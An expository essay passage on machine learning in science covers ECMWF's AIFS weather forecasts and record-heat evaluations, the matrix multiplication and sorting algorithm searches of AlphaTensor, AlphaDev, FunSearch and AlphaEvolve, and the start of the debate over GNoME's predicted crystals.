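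*AIFS ENS becomes operational*, by Lang and Magnusson, describes a network with 229 million parameters that receives random numbers partway through its calculation. During training, the network makes two forecasts from different random numbers, and the program scores them as a pair. Each ensemble member needs only one pass through the network per time step, whereas a diffusion model needs many. Lang and Magnusson say this approach was also more accurate than diffusion in ECMWF's tests. DeepMind has adopted the same kind of score for FGN, GenCast's successor. The FGN paper, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), still credits GenCast as the first learned model to beat ECMWF's ensemble significantly at high resolution.

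### AIFS in daily use

ECMWF began issuing single forecasts from AIFS, its machine-learned model, operationally on 25 February 2025 and ensemble forecasts on 1 July. AIFS and ECMWF's physics model now forecast the same weather every day before it happens, which provides better evidence than a developer's test on old data. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS does better on most variables, at the surface and higher in the atmosphere, with errors typically 5 to 15% lower. For precipitation the gain is about 10%, equivalent to forecasting half a day to a day further ahead.

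The physics model still has some advantages over AIFS. AIFS locates tropical cyclones much more accurately but tends to make them too weak. Its resolution is about 31 km, compared with 9 km for the physics model. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the physics model as "indispensable for high-resolution fields". In April 2025 a storm brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to parts of the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early warning of the storm but predicted too little rain, and the learned ensemble underestimated it more. Two weeks later, during a heatwave in France, the learned ensemble came closer to the observed temperatures.

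Wind near the ground is the clearest exception to AIFS's lead. Kocsis and Baran compared the two ensembles with measurements from more than 9,000 weather stations in the autumn of 2025. The physics ensemble forecast 10-metre wind speed better at every lead time, by about 4% in CRPS. But ECMWF's advisory committee, reviewing the same year, reported that AIFS led for 10-metre wind, especially over Europe.

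Both findings may be right. Lang and Magnusson found that the physics ensemble did better on 10-metre wind against station measurements, and matching a 31 km analysis is an easier test for a model that runs at 31 km. Local terrain affects the wind at a station in a valley or on a headland, but a coarse grid smooths that terrain away, and Kocsis and Baran think resolution may explain part of their result. The physics ensemble's advantage was also limited. Both raw ensembles did worse than a baseline that used only the last 50 wind speeds observed at each station. After a routine statistical correction, both beat the baseline up to day 11, and the gap between them nearly vanished after the first few days. A forecaster who applies such corrections would lose little by using AIFS.

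ECMWF upgraded both versions of AIFS on 12 May 2026, adding ocean waves and snow cover to the ensemble. On the same day it stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and Microsoft's Aurora. The wind comparison covers only the earlier version.

### Record-breaking weather

A common objection to learned models is that they can only reproduce what they have seen. Keisler described his own network as interpolating between past patterns. A network might be less accurate in record heat, when people most need a good forecast, whereas physics equations still apply at temperatures above the previous record.

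Early evidence supported this worry. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues (not the group that studied ESM-2) published a global assessment of record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They found that, compared with ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast, learned models predicted records too rarely and underestimated their severity.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this compares two different things. The learned models in such studies mostly output an average of possible outcomes, while the physics forecast is one possible outcome. An average will nearly always be milder than a record, even if many of the outcomes averaged are records. They instead compared ensembles, using the operational versions of GenCast and FGN, over all land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it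 exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble. For the learned ensembles, the share was 9% to 21%, depending on the model and the lead time. At three days ahead, records occurred 48% more often than the physics ensemble predicted, whereas FGN's predicted frequency was almost exactly right. A statistical correction cut the physics ensemble's share of missed records to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often. Wessel and colleagues studied heat in a single year, so the study provides little evidence about storms. *Beyond the record* (2026) covers more variables and also finds that probabilistic learned systems beat leading physics systems in most cases, even when conditions exceed local records.

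The choice of test also affects the ranking of single forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the physics model usually scores better when the test includes only days with an extreme event. Such a test never penalises false alarms, so a forecaster who predicted a record every day would do well on it. When false alarms matter more than misses, the learned models usually score better. The forecasts contain similar amounts of information about extremes, and most of the difference in scores comes from how readily the models predict them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) statistically adjusts every model's forecasts to remove the effect of that readiness, and finds that GraphCast and FuXi, a Chinese model, are the most informative in most settings.

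The claim that learned models generally fail on record-breaking weather therefore looks wrong, at least for heat. They can probably forecast record heat because a local record is rarely a global one. A temperature of 40 °C was unprecedented in London in 2022 but familiar in Spain, and the network applies the same learned rules in both places. This would help less with weather that has no precedent anywhere, such as in a much warmer climate. AIFS also forecasts cyclones that are too weak, which is a deficiency however forecasts of records are scored.

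### Little dependence on general AI, much on physics

None of these systems contains a language model, learns from text or starts from the parameters of a general-purpose model, but they do borrow methods from other AI research. Keisler based his design on earlier networks that simulated fluids and other physical systems, GenCast uses attention and the diffusion technique behind image generators, and AIFS is built around a transformer. But GraphCast beat ECMWF's model mainly with message passing, which most resembles the methods used in programs for simulating physics, so a pause in language research would probably not have prevented it. A single author with $370 of computing came close to matching ECMWF's model, and a public weather service now runs its own system.

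They depend much more on physics models, starting with their training data, ERA5, which is partly the output of ECMWF's physics model. Training on ERA5 resembles distilling that model, yet the learned models now outperform it. This is possible because data assimilation keeps correcting the simulation with observations. A network that learns to predict each corrected state from the previous one can learn how the atmosphere really changed, including changes that the physics model gets wrong. Lam and colleagues nevertheless warn against treating GraphCast as a replacement for traditional methods, since it needs large amounts of data prepared by physics-based assimilation.

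AIFS still takes its starting state from the physics system every day, so changes to that system can break AIFS. After one upgrade to the physics model altered the soil moisture in the starting states, AIFS began to produce blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault that ECMWF staff nicknamed "rain pox". The network had learned that wet soil and rain go together and was in effect treating the soil as a cause of the rain. ECMWF corrected the soil data and retrained the network to rely on it less. In 2026, tests showed that the first AIFS ensemble also did worse when it started from the next version of the physics model, so ECMWF had to upgrade both on the same day.

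A learned model can replace the step that predicts next week's weather from today's, but it can't yet replace the organisation that works out what today's weather is. The cost of the archive is discouraging for anyone who hopes to copy this success in another science. Keisler spent $370, but relied on a data set that had taken decades of observation and an enormous amount of computing to make.

### Forecasting directly from observations

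Several groups are trying to remove the physics model altogether. In 2022, Keisler called this the most ambitious next step and argued that a system that predicts future observations directly from earlier ones could in principle beat physics-based forecasts, because it could learn effects that the equations don't properly include. Aardvark, which Anna Allen and colleagues described in 2025, was among the first systems to forecast directly from observations.

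ECMWF's own project, AI-DOP (direct observation prediction), trains a network on historical measurements of the atmosphere, ocean and land to predict what the instruments will record next. The network doesn't need the detailed physical models of instruments that forecasters normally use to convert the radiation a satellite measures into temperature or humidity. It also learns how satellite readings relate to conventional measurements, so it can estimate the wind where nobody measures it directly.

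Pinnington reports medium-range forecasts made without data assimilation, and steady progress between versions in May, June and August 2025. Skipping assimilation would get warnings out sooner and make it easier to use new kinds of satellite sensor. He lists more accurate forecasts only as a potential benefit. The learned system that ECMWF runs every day still starts from the physics model's analysis.

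## Algorithm discovery from AlphaTensor and AlphaDev to AlphaEvolve, 2022–2026

Protein and weather networks learn from archives that scientists spent decades building. A program that searches for better algorithms needs no such archive, because a computer can run each candidate and measure how well it works. DeepMind used this advantage to train two narrow systems by reinforcement learning, AlphaTensor in 2022 and AlphaDev in 2023. Its later systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, instead use a language model to write the candidates. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both worked on matrix multiplication, so their results allow a fairly direct comparison between a specialised system and a general one.

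### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Most of the arithmetic inside a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, so even a small improvement in the method could save a lot of computing. The product of two 2×2 matrices is

$$\begin{pmatrix} a_1 & a_2\\ a_3 & a_4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} b_1 & b_2\\ b_3 & b_4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} a_1b_1+a_2b_3 & a_1b_2+a_2b_4\\ a_3b_1+a_4b_3 & a_3b_2+a_4b_4\end{pmatrix},$$

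which takes eight multiplications of one number by another. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

$$\begin{aligned} m_1&=(a_1+a_4)(b_1+b_4), & m_2&=(a_3+a_4)\,b_1, & m_3&=a_1(b_2-b_4),\\ m_4&=a_4(b_3-b_1), & m_5&=(a_1+a_2)\,b_4, & m_6&=(a_3-a_1)(b_1+b_2),\\ m_7&=(a_2-a_4)(b_3+b_4). \end{aligned}$$

Every entry of the answer is a sum or difference of these products. The top right entry, for example, is *m₃* + *m₅* = *a₁b₂* − *a₁b₄* + *a₁b₄* + *a₂b₄*, where the two *a₁b₄* terms cancel to leave *a₁b₂* + *a₂b₄*.

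Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it saves no work on a single pair of small matrices. It saves work on larger matrices because the letters in its formulas can also stand for blocks of numbers. To multiply two 4×4 matrices, one can cut each into four 2×2 blocks and apply the seven formulas to the blocks. Each of the seven block products takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49, compared with 64 by the ordinary method. When the blocks are large, multiplying two of them takes far longer than adding them, so the extra additions hardly matter.

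If a method multiplies *n*×*n* matrices with *R* multiplications, applying it to blocks within blocks multiplies *N*×*N* matrices with

$$N^{\log_n R}$$

multiplications. Saving one multiplication in the small case therefore lowers the exponent, and the benefit grows with the size of the matrices. The last column below shows the effect of using each 4×4 method six times over, on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns.

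| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Exponent | Multiplications for 4,096×4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 3 | 68.7 billion |
| Strassen's, applied twice | 49 | 2.81 | 13.8 billion |
| AlphaEvolve's | 48 | 2.79 | 12.2 billion |
| AlphaTensor's, modulo 2 only | 47 | 2.78 | 10.8 billion |

In practice the savings are smaller, because these counts omit additions and real programs stop dividing the matrices long before reaching single numbers. Theorists have proved that exponents below 2.373 are possible, but *Finding Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university slides, describes those results as impractical. People who want usable algorithms look for savings in small cases such as 4×4.

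### AlphaTensor's single-player game

To search for such savings by computer, mathematicians record which products belong in which entry of the answer. Let *T_ijk* be 1 if *a_i b_j* is part of entry *c_k*, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices this three-dimensional table, or tensor, has 64 entries, of which eight are 1. Each multiplication in an algorithm adds a simple pattern to the table. Strassen's *m₃* uses *a₁*, uses *b₂* − *b₄*, and contributes to *c₂* and *c₄*, so three short lists describe it: *u* = (1, 0, 0, 0), *v* = (0, 1, 0, −1) and *w* = (0, 1, 0, 1). An algorithm with *R* multiplications is a way of writing the whole table as a sum of *R* such patterns:

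$$T=\sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)}\otimes v^{(r)}\otimes w^{(r)}.$$

Finding the smallest possible *R* is very hard. The best known method for 3×3 matrices dates from 1976 and uses 23 multiplications. Nobody knows whether 22 would be enough.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a game for one player. The game starts with the table *T*. On each move, the player chooses three lists, subtracts their pattern from the table and loses one point. The player wins by reducing every entry to zero. A player who reaches the move limit first receives a penalty that depends on what is left in the table. Strassen's method is a win in seven moves. A winning algorithm needs no separate proof of correctness, because the subtracted patterns must add up to *T*.

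AlphaTensor learned to play this game using the same method as AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and shogi without studying human games. A neural network takes in the current table, proposes candidate moves and estimates how many more moves the player will need. A tree search explores these candidates several moves ahead and picks a move. After the game, training brings the network's candidates closer to the moves the search selected, and its estimates closer to the number of moves actually needed, so the next search starts with better candidate moves and estimates. The player usually has more than a trillion possible moves, compared with a few hundred in Go, so the search can only sample them.

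Fawzi and colleagues also built a good deal of knowledge about the problem into AlphaTensor. Splitting a table into patterns is hard but adding random patterns together is trivial, so they generated five million solved examples that way for the network to imitate. They had AlphaTensor play each problem in about 100,000 different coordinate systems, because a solution in any of them converts easily into a solution in the original one. The network is a transformer whose structure ignores the order of the table's rows and columns, since that order doesn't affect the answer. Training took about a week on 64 cores of Google's AI chips, while 1,600 other processes played the games.

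According to Google DeepMind (2022), AlphaTensor started without any knowledge of existing algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 essentially different methods with 49 multiplications, but none with fewer. It did better on some rectangular matrices, for example lowering the record for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one from 80 multiplications to 76.

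Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved on one of these results. AlphaTensor had found a way to multiply 5×5 matrices modulo 2 with 96 multiplications, and they published a method with 95. Their search technique uses no neural network. It makes random changes to a correct algorithm that keep it correct, and these changes occasionally make it possible to remove a multiplication.

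Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program, so Fawzi and colleagues ran a second experiment that also rewarded AlphaTensor for speed on a particular chip. The algorithms it found were faster than Strassen's on that chip, even though they used the same number of multiplications and more additions, because the chip could combine their steps more efficiently. They lost much of this advantage on a different chip. A later article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, still described AlphaTensor's results as more theoretical than practical.

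AlphaTensor is an agent in the same limited sense as a chess program. Unlike AlphaFold 2, it supports Gwern's prediction that systems that choose what to learn from would overtake those that learn from fixed data. Most of AlphaTensor's experience came from its own games, and training on both these games and the fixed set of solved examples worked much better than training on either alone. A program can play millions of such games because a computer scores them instantly and without error.

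### AlphaDev and the sorting library

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) applied the AlphaZero method to sorting, which computers do trillions of times a day. A standard sorting program divides a long list into short ones and passes them to small routines for lists of three, four or five items. The researchers used their system, AlphaDev, to try to improve these routines.

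Each move in the game adds one assembly instruction to a program. These instructions are the elementary steps a processor carries out, such as copying a value or comparing two. The game then runs the program on test lists and gives points for putting items in the right order and for being short or fast. A single wrong instruction can make an otherwise correct program fail, so good programs are hard to find by gradual improvement.

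AlphaDev sorted three items with 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and five items with 42 instead of 46. For four items, it matched the human version's 28. It saved an instruction in the three-item program by simplifying a step that calculates the smallest of *A*, *B* and *C*. An earlier step has already ensured that *B* ≤ *C*, so the program only needs the smaller of *A* and *B*. An exhaustive search that took more than three days confirmed that no program can sort three items with fewer than 17 instructions.

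Mankowitz and colleagues translated the new routines into C++, and the maintainers of LLVM's standard C++ library, which several million people use, accepted them. The routines were up to 70% faster on lists of five items but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000, since a long sort spends most of its time on other steps. Much of the 70% probably came from avoiding conditional jumps, which the best human routines already did. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the speed partly to this, and the five-item routine added to the library has 43 instructions, only three fewer than the human version.

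AlphaDev's advantage over simpler computer search also depended on the task. Mankowitz and colleagues compared it with a random search that edited a program and usually kept the changes that improved it. The random search failed to find the best routines when it started from nothing. When it started from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev with less computing on the routines for sorting three, four and five items, which were the ones that went into the library. AlphaDev kept a clear lead on routines that accept lists of varying length, where a shorter program is not always faster. AlphaDev considered at most 12 million programs, while the random search considered up to 31 trillion.

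### FunSearch and the change of method

Evolutionary search over programs is decades older than AlphaDev. A computer keeps a collection of programs, changes some at random, and retains those that score best. Most random changes break a program, so researchers had to write rules for making sensible changes, and good rules are hard to design. A language model trained on code can suggest the kind of change a programmer might try.

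FunSearch uses a language model this way. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) reported a result on the cap set problem, a simple version of which appears in the card game Set. Each card has four features, each with three possible values, so there are 3⁴ = 81 cards. Three cards form a set if each feature is the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set, and the largest possible one has 20 cards. Mathematicians want to know the size of the largest cap set for *n* features, but they know it exactly only up to *n* = 6.

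With eight features there are 6,561 possible cards and far too many collections to check. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a simple program that goes through the cards in some order and keeps each one that does not complete a set, but they left the function that decides the order for the language model to write. In every round, FunSearch gives the model two of the better versions so far and prompts it for another, and an automatic scorer counts how many cards the new version collects. FunSearch divides the versions into separate groups, called islands, and periodically replaces the worst half of the islands with copies from the rest, so that the search does not settle too early on one idea.

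After about a million attempts, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 cards, beating the earlier record of 496. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code. They chose a fast model over a better one, and say the choice made little difference as long as the model had learned from enough code. FunSearch's success depended mainly on the scorer and the number of attempts.

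FunSearch returns a short program that people can read. One function, for a related problem, treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three. After reading it, Romera-Paredes and colleagues checked that the resulting structure was symmetric within those groups, and used this symmetry to build much larger structures. Similarly, Fawzi and colleagues used a pattern in AlphaTensor's small solutions for one kind of matrix to find a general algorithm. These cases soften the contrast that *The new AI for science is different* draws between networks that give answers and language models that give methods, because when the answer is an algorithm, people can study it whichever kind of system found it.

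### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

FunSearch could improve one Python function of 10 to 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that uses the Gemini models, which also power Google's chatbot, to rewrite whole files in any programming language. It needs thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions, so each attempt can take hours to score.

The user supplies a description of the problem, a complete but possibly crude starting program with marks around the parts that may change, and a scorer. For matrix multiplication, the starting program chose random numbers for the lists *u*, *v* and *w* and adjusted them little by little to bring the sum of the patterns closer to *T*. AlphaEvolve then repeated the following cycle:

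1. It draws a program to improve from its database, along with a few others that may contain useful ideas.
2. It assembles a prompt with these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A Gemini model replies with changes, each giving a passage of code to remove and the passage to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the changes and runs the new program. Easy tests come first, so that it wastes little time on bad ideas. For matrix multiplication, the score depends on the lowest number of multiplications the program reaches and how often it does so from different random starts.
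5. It stores the program and its score in the database, which keeps a variety of good programs as well as the very best.

According to Google DeepMind (2025), the faster Gemini model, Flash, generates a wide range of ideas, while the stronger model, Pro, occasionally produces better ones.

For matrix multiplication, Gemini's changes included random noise that kept the search from getting stuck and a penalty for numbers far from a whole or half number. The version that Novikov and colleagues print took 15 rounds of changes. Gemini wrote a better search program, and that program, not Gemini, found the new multiplication method. The scorer rounds the numbers to the nearest whole or half number before checking them, so an algorithm that is only approximately right gets no credit.

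### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's search program found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in this setting in 56 years. Some older methods use fewer than 49, but they require *ab* to equal *ba*. This is true of numbers but generally not of the blocks that make up a larger matrix, so these methods can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

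The new method uses complex numbers. It also gives correct answers for real matrices, but multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so the saving disappears for small real matrices. In June 2025 the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted it into an equivalent method that uses ordinary fractions instead, which avoids the extra multiplications.

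On ordinary arithmetic, a general-purpose model did better than AlphaTensor, but the comparison was not quite even. AlphaTensor's developers had limited it in advance to the whole numbers from −2 to 2, which ruled out AlphaEvolve's method. Judging by the printed changes, AlphaEvolve's starting program already used complex numbers, and its scorer already accepted halves. Part of the improvement therefore came from people choosing a better space to search.

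AlphaEvolve improved the records for 14 matrix sizes. None of the earlier records belonged to AlphaTensor, according to the references in Novikov and colleagues' paper. They came from mathematicians and specialised search programs, including four from Kauers and Moosbauer. For 5×5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the best earlier method, which uses 93 multiplications. By 2025, conventional search by experts had evidently produced better results on this problem than AlphaTensor had in 2022.

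Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other open problems in mathematics, mostly ones where the task is to construct the largest or smallest possible object with a given property. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched records may already be the best possible. In one improvement, it found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central one, where the record was 592. It made a much smaller improvement on a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, lowering a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems where AlphaEvolve beat the record, and helped to phrase them for the system.

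AlphaEvolve brought Google more immediate benefits in its own computing. It wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. Measurements after the formula was introduced showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It sped up one version of the attention calculation by 32%. It also simplified a circuit in an upcoming AI chip, but the ordinary design software found the same simplification independently.

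Google could have used deep reinforcement learning for the scheduling job, as it had for sorting. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and engineers could read it, correct it and predict what it would do. Here a general-purpose model produced a narrow tool, a formula that runs without a language model. This fits Drexler's expectation that AI services would develop other services.

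AlphaEvolve poses a problem for anyone who wants to advance scientific tools without advancing general AI, because the system that improves bounds in geometry also makes Gemini, its own language model, cheaper to train. Novikov and colleagues call the training gains moderate and say that each round of improvement takes months. They also suggest training future Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve has found, which would link progress in the scientific tool more closely to progress in the general model.

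### What the language model and the search each contribute

Novikov and colleagues disabled parts of AlphaEvolve to see which ones mattered. One version had no evolution, so Gemini received the same starting program every time and could not build on earlier successes. Another used only a small language model to propose changes. Other versions left out the background information in the prompt, restricted the changes to one function, or stopped the model from improving its own instructions. All these versions did worse than the complete system on matrix multiplication. On the sphere problem, they tested only the versions without evolution and without background information, and both again did worse.

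Evolution and a strong model therefore both help AlphaEvolve, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger models. The difference is probably due to the size of the task, since a small model can write a passable 15-line function but struggles to make consistent changes across hundreds of lines. None of the experiments replaced Gemini with random edits or hand-written rules, so they don't show how AlphaEvolve would perform without a language model. The best available evidence on that question comes from specialists such as Kauers and Moosbauer, who reached many of the same results without a language model, but only on matrix multiplication and with a method designed for it.

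The language model's main advantage may be how quickly it can be applied to a new problem. To use AlphaEvolve on one, a mathematician writes a description and a scorer, whereas AlphaTensor would need a new game, a new network and a week of training. This supports Bostrom's argument that the variety of tasks would favour software able to take on new ones by itself.

Even so, the preparation can take much human effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that these users spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Bostrom's other prediction, that a free search will satisfy the stated criterion in ways nobody intended, helps explain why. If a function must be positive everywhere but the scorer checks it at only a thousand points, a function that is negative between those points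 can pass. An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores best, so it tends to find and keep solutions that exploit such mistakes in the scorer. In science, these solutions waste time and produce false results, but so far they have not involved the seizure of resources that worried Bostrom.

### Wider tests and successors

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several (summarised in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, 2026). The improvements included new bounds for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve also found the best arrangement of tiles for a question from the 2025 International Mathematical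 Olympiad.

An Olympiad problem that asks for the best arrangement also requires a proof that no better one exists. AlphaEvolve can show that an object exists by constructing it, but a high score does not prove that the object is the best possible. Georgiev and colleagues therefore linked it to two other Google systems, Deep Think, which reasons in ordinary language, and AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check. Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, on the use of AlphaEvolve in theoretical computer science, states that either a computer must be able to confirm the result without human help or an expert must certify it.

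When DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, outside scientists could not use it. Mario Krenn, who leads a group called the Artificial Scientist Lab, told Scientific American that the paper was "quite spectacular", but he could then judge the system only by its published results. Programmers elsewhere soon wrote their own versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 test problems. It also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 when all three had the same budget. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is weak evidence of which system is better, because it sets new runs against published figures, but it shows that the method does not depend on anything DeepMind kept secret.

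CodeEvolve did well with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If governments restricted the development of more powerful general AI, algorithm search of this kind could continue with existing models, which no later restriction could easily remove. It might improve more slowly, since AlphaEvolve performed better with better models.

By 2026 researchers were applying the method well beyond mathematics. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses it to speed up calculations on data that stay encrypted, and *CVEvolve* (2026) searches for ways to process scientific data. Related systems write complete scientific software.

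General-purpose models have begun to solve open problems without this kind of search. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 5.6 Pro models resolved many of the questions that Erdős left open. A later internal model, Astra, produced ten results on longstanding problems, including a disproof of one of Alain Connes's conjectures. A half-finished proof has no obvious numerical score, so a search like AlphaEvolve's could not have reached these results through gradual improvements.

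### A general proposer with a specialised scorer

At DeepMind, a general model has taken over work that narrow systems used to do. AlphaEvolve finds matrix multiplication algorithms for ordinary arithmetic that are at least as good as AlphaTensor's, and it works on many other problems too. But Gemini mainly replaced the part of the system that proposes candidates. The part that judges them is still specific to each problem, and the results are useful only if it is correct. Users can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to score with code, such as simplicity, but Novikov and colleagues did not optimise AlphaEvolve for this and rely mainly on running the code.

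Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic scorer, which excludes any task that requires experiments by hand. A weak proposer depends most on fast automatic scoring because it needs more attempts. In a laboratory that can test ten candidates a day, FunSearch's million attempts would take about 270 years, whereas 3,000 attempts by a system like AlphaEvolve would take ten months. A better proposer can work with a slower and more expensive scorer, so stronger general models could make this method practical in some laboratory sciences. Results from OpenAI's models in mathematics also suggest that better proposers depend less on the scorer, since those models needed a reliable check only at the end.

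This counts against the view that narrow systems can do everything general ones can in this field, because a more capable general model reduces the work the scorer has to do. It is less of a problem for people who only want the products, since Strassen-like formulas, sorting routines and scheduling rules all work without AI once someone has found them. Anyone can check a formula for multiplying matrices by expanding the brackets.

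## Materials discovery and the dispute over GNoME, 2023–2026

To check a proposed new material, a chemist has to make it, which can take months, so materials scientists start with a quicker test, a quantum-mechanical calculation of whether the material would be stable. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) had found 2.2 million new crystals that passed. Chemists soon replied that many of them were variants of known crystals, would not form as predicted or had no likely use, and by late 2025 some critics were calling for the GNoME paper's retraction. Much of the dispute is about how much chemists can infer about a real material from a good result in the calculation.

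### When a crystal counts as stable

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction. Researchers usually estimate its energy with density functional theory (DFT), which works from the electron density at each point because the exact equations for many interacting electrons are too hard to solve. They then compare this energy with that of mixtures of other substances the same atoms could form, because a crystal tends to break down into such a mixture if the mixture has lower energy.

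Suppose the elements A and B form one known compound, AB, whose energy is 400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the pure elements. A chemist proposes A₃B, and DFT puts its energy at −150 meV per atom on the same scale. The same four atoms could instead form two atoms of pure A, at 0, and one unit of AB, at −400, for an average of −200 meV per atom. That is 50 meV per atom lower than A₃B, so A₃B is unstable. If A₃B were at −220, it would be stable by 20 meV per atom.

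On a graph of energy against the share of B, the convex hull is the line that joins the stable substances and has every other substance above it. A candidate's distance from the hull is

$$\Delta E = E_{\text{candidate}} - \min_{w}\sum_k w_k E_k,$$

where *E_k* is the energy per atom of each rival substance and *w_k* the share of the atoms that goes into it. The minimum covers every mixture with the candidate's composition. A positive result is the candidate's energy above the hull, and a candidate at zero or below counts as stable. With three or more elements the line becomes a surface, but the calculation is the same.

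New discoveries can lower the hull. Suppose A₃B has an energy of −220 meV per atom and someone then finds A₂B at −320. A mixture of A and A₂B with the composition of A₃B averages −240, so A₃B is now 20 meV per atom above the hull, although its own energy hasn't changed.

The hull is also an imperfect guide to what people can make. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite but does not turn into graphite at any noticeable rate. Conversely, chemists may know of no workable way to make a compound that lies on the hull.

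### GNoME, step by step

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, started with about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results. Running DFT on every conceivable crystal would cost far too much, so they trained a network to pick out the candidates worth calculating. Each round of the search had five steps:

1. One program modifies known crystals by swapping elements for similar ones, sometimes at only some of the positions an element occupies. Over the whole project it produced more than a billion candidates. Another program proposes chemical formulas without structures, under looser rules about electric charge than chemists normally use, because the usual rules exclude real compounds such as Li₁₅Si₄.
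2. A graph neural network predicts each candidate's energy. For a candidate with a structure, it links atoms less than 4 Å apart, passes messages along the links for a few rounds and outputs the total energy. Ten separately trained networks make the prediction, and their disagreement indicates how uncertain it is.
3. The system discards candidates that the networks place too far above the hull. For each promising formula, it generates 100 random arrangements of the atoms.
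4. DFT calculates the energies of the remaining candidates.
5. The results become training data for the next round, and the stable crystals join the pool that the first program modifies.

This is active learning, in which a model's predictions help decide what data it learns from next. After six rounds, the network's average error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom. The hit rate is the share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable by comparison with the Materials Project. It rose from under 6% to over 80% for candidates with a structure, and from under 3% to 33% for those with only a formula. GNoME therefore supports Gwern's prediction about systems that choose their own data, although it chose which calculations to run, and these are much cheaper than experiments.

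GNoME's search found 2.2 million structures with energies below the old convex hull, the boundary used to judge whether a crystal is stable. Most were unstable relative to other new structures, leaving 381,000 on the updated hull. Together with the earlier entries that remained stable, this made 421,000 stable crystals, up from 48,000.

When Merchant and colleagues recalculated GNoME's stable crystals of two or three elements with a more accurate version of DFT, 84% remained stable. They also found that other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, which is evidence that it can predict crystals that exist. These matches do not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other GNoME crystals chemists tried and failed to make.

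In the announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) described the 2.2 million crystals as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They did not explain the figure, but they credit computational searches with finding 28,000 stable materials over the previous decade, and at that rate 2.2 million would take 786 years. Those 28,000 were on the hull, however, so the fairer comparison is with the roughly 380,000 that GNoME added to it, which gives about 136 years.

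### Are the crystals new, credible and useful?

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), who had decades of experience making new compounds, assessed GNoME's list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* They asked whether each compound was more than a trivial extension of known ones, whether anyone could expect to make it, and whether there was any evidence of a use for it. They found "scant evidence" of any that met all three criteria.

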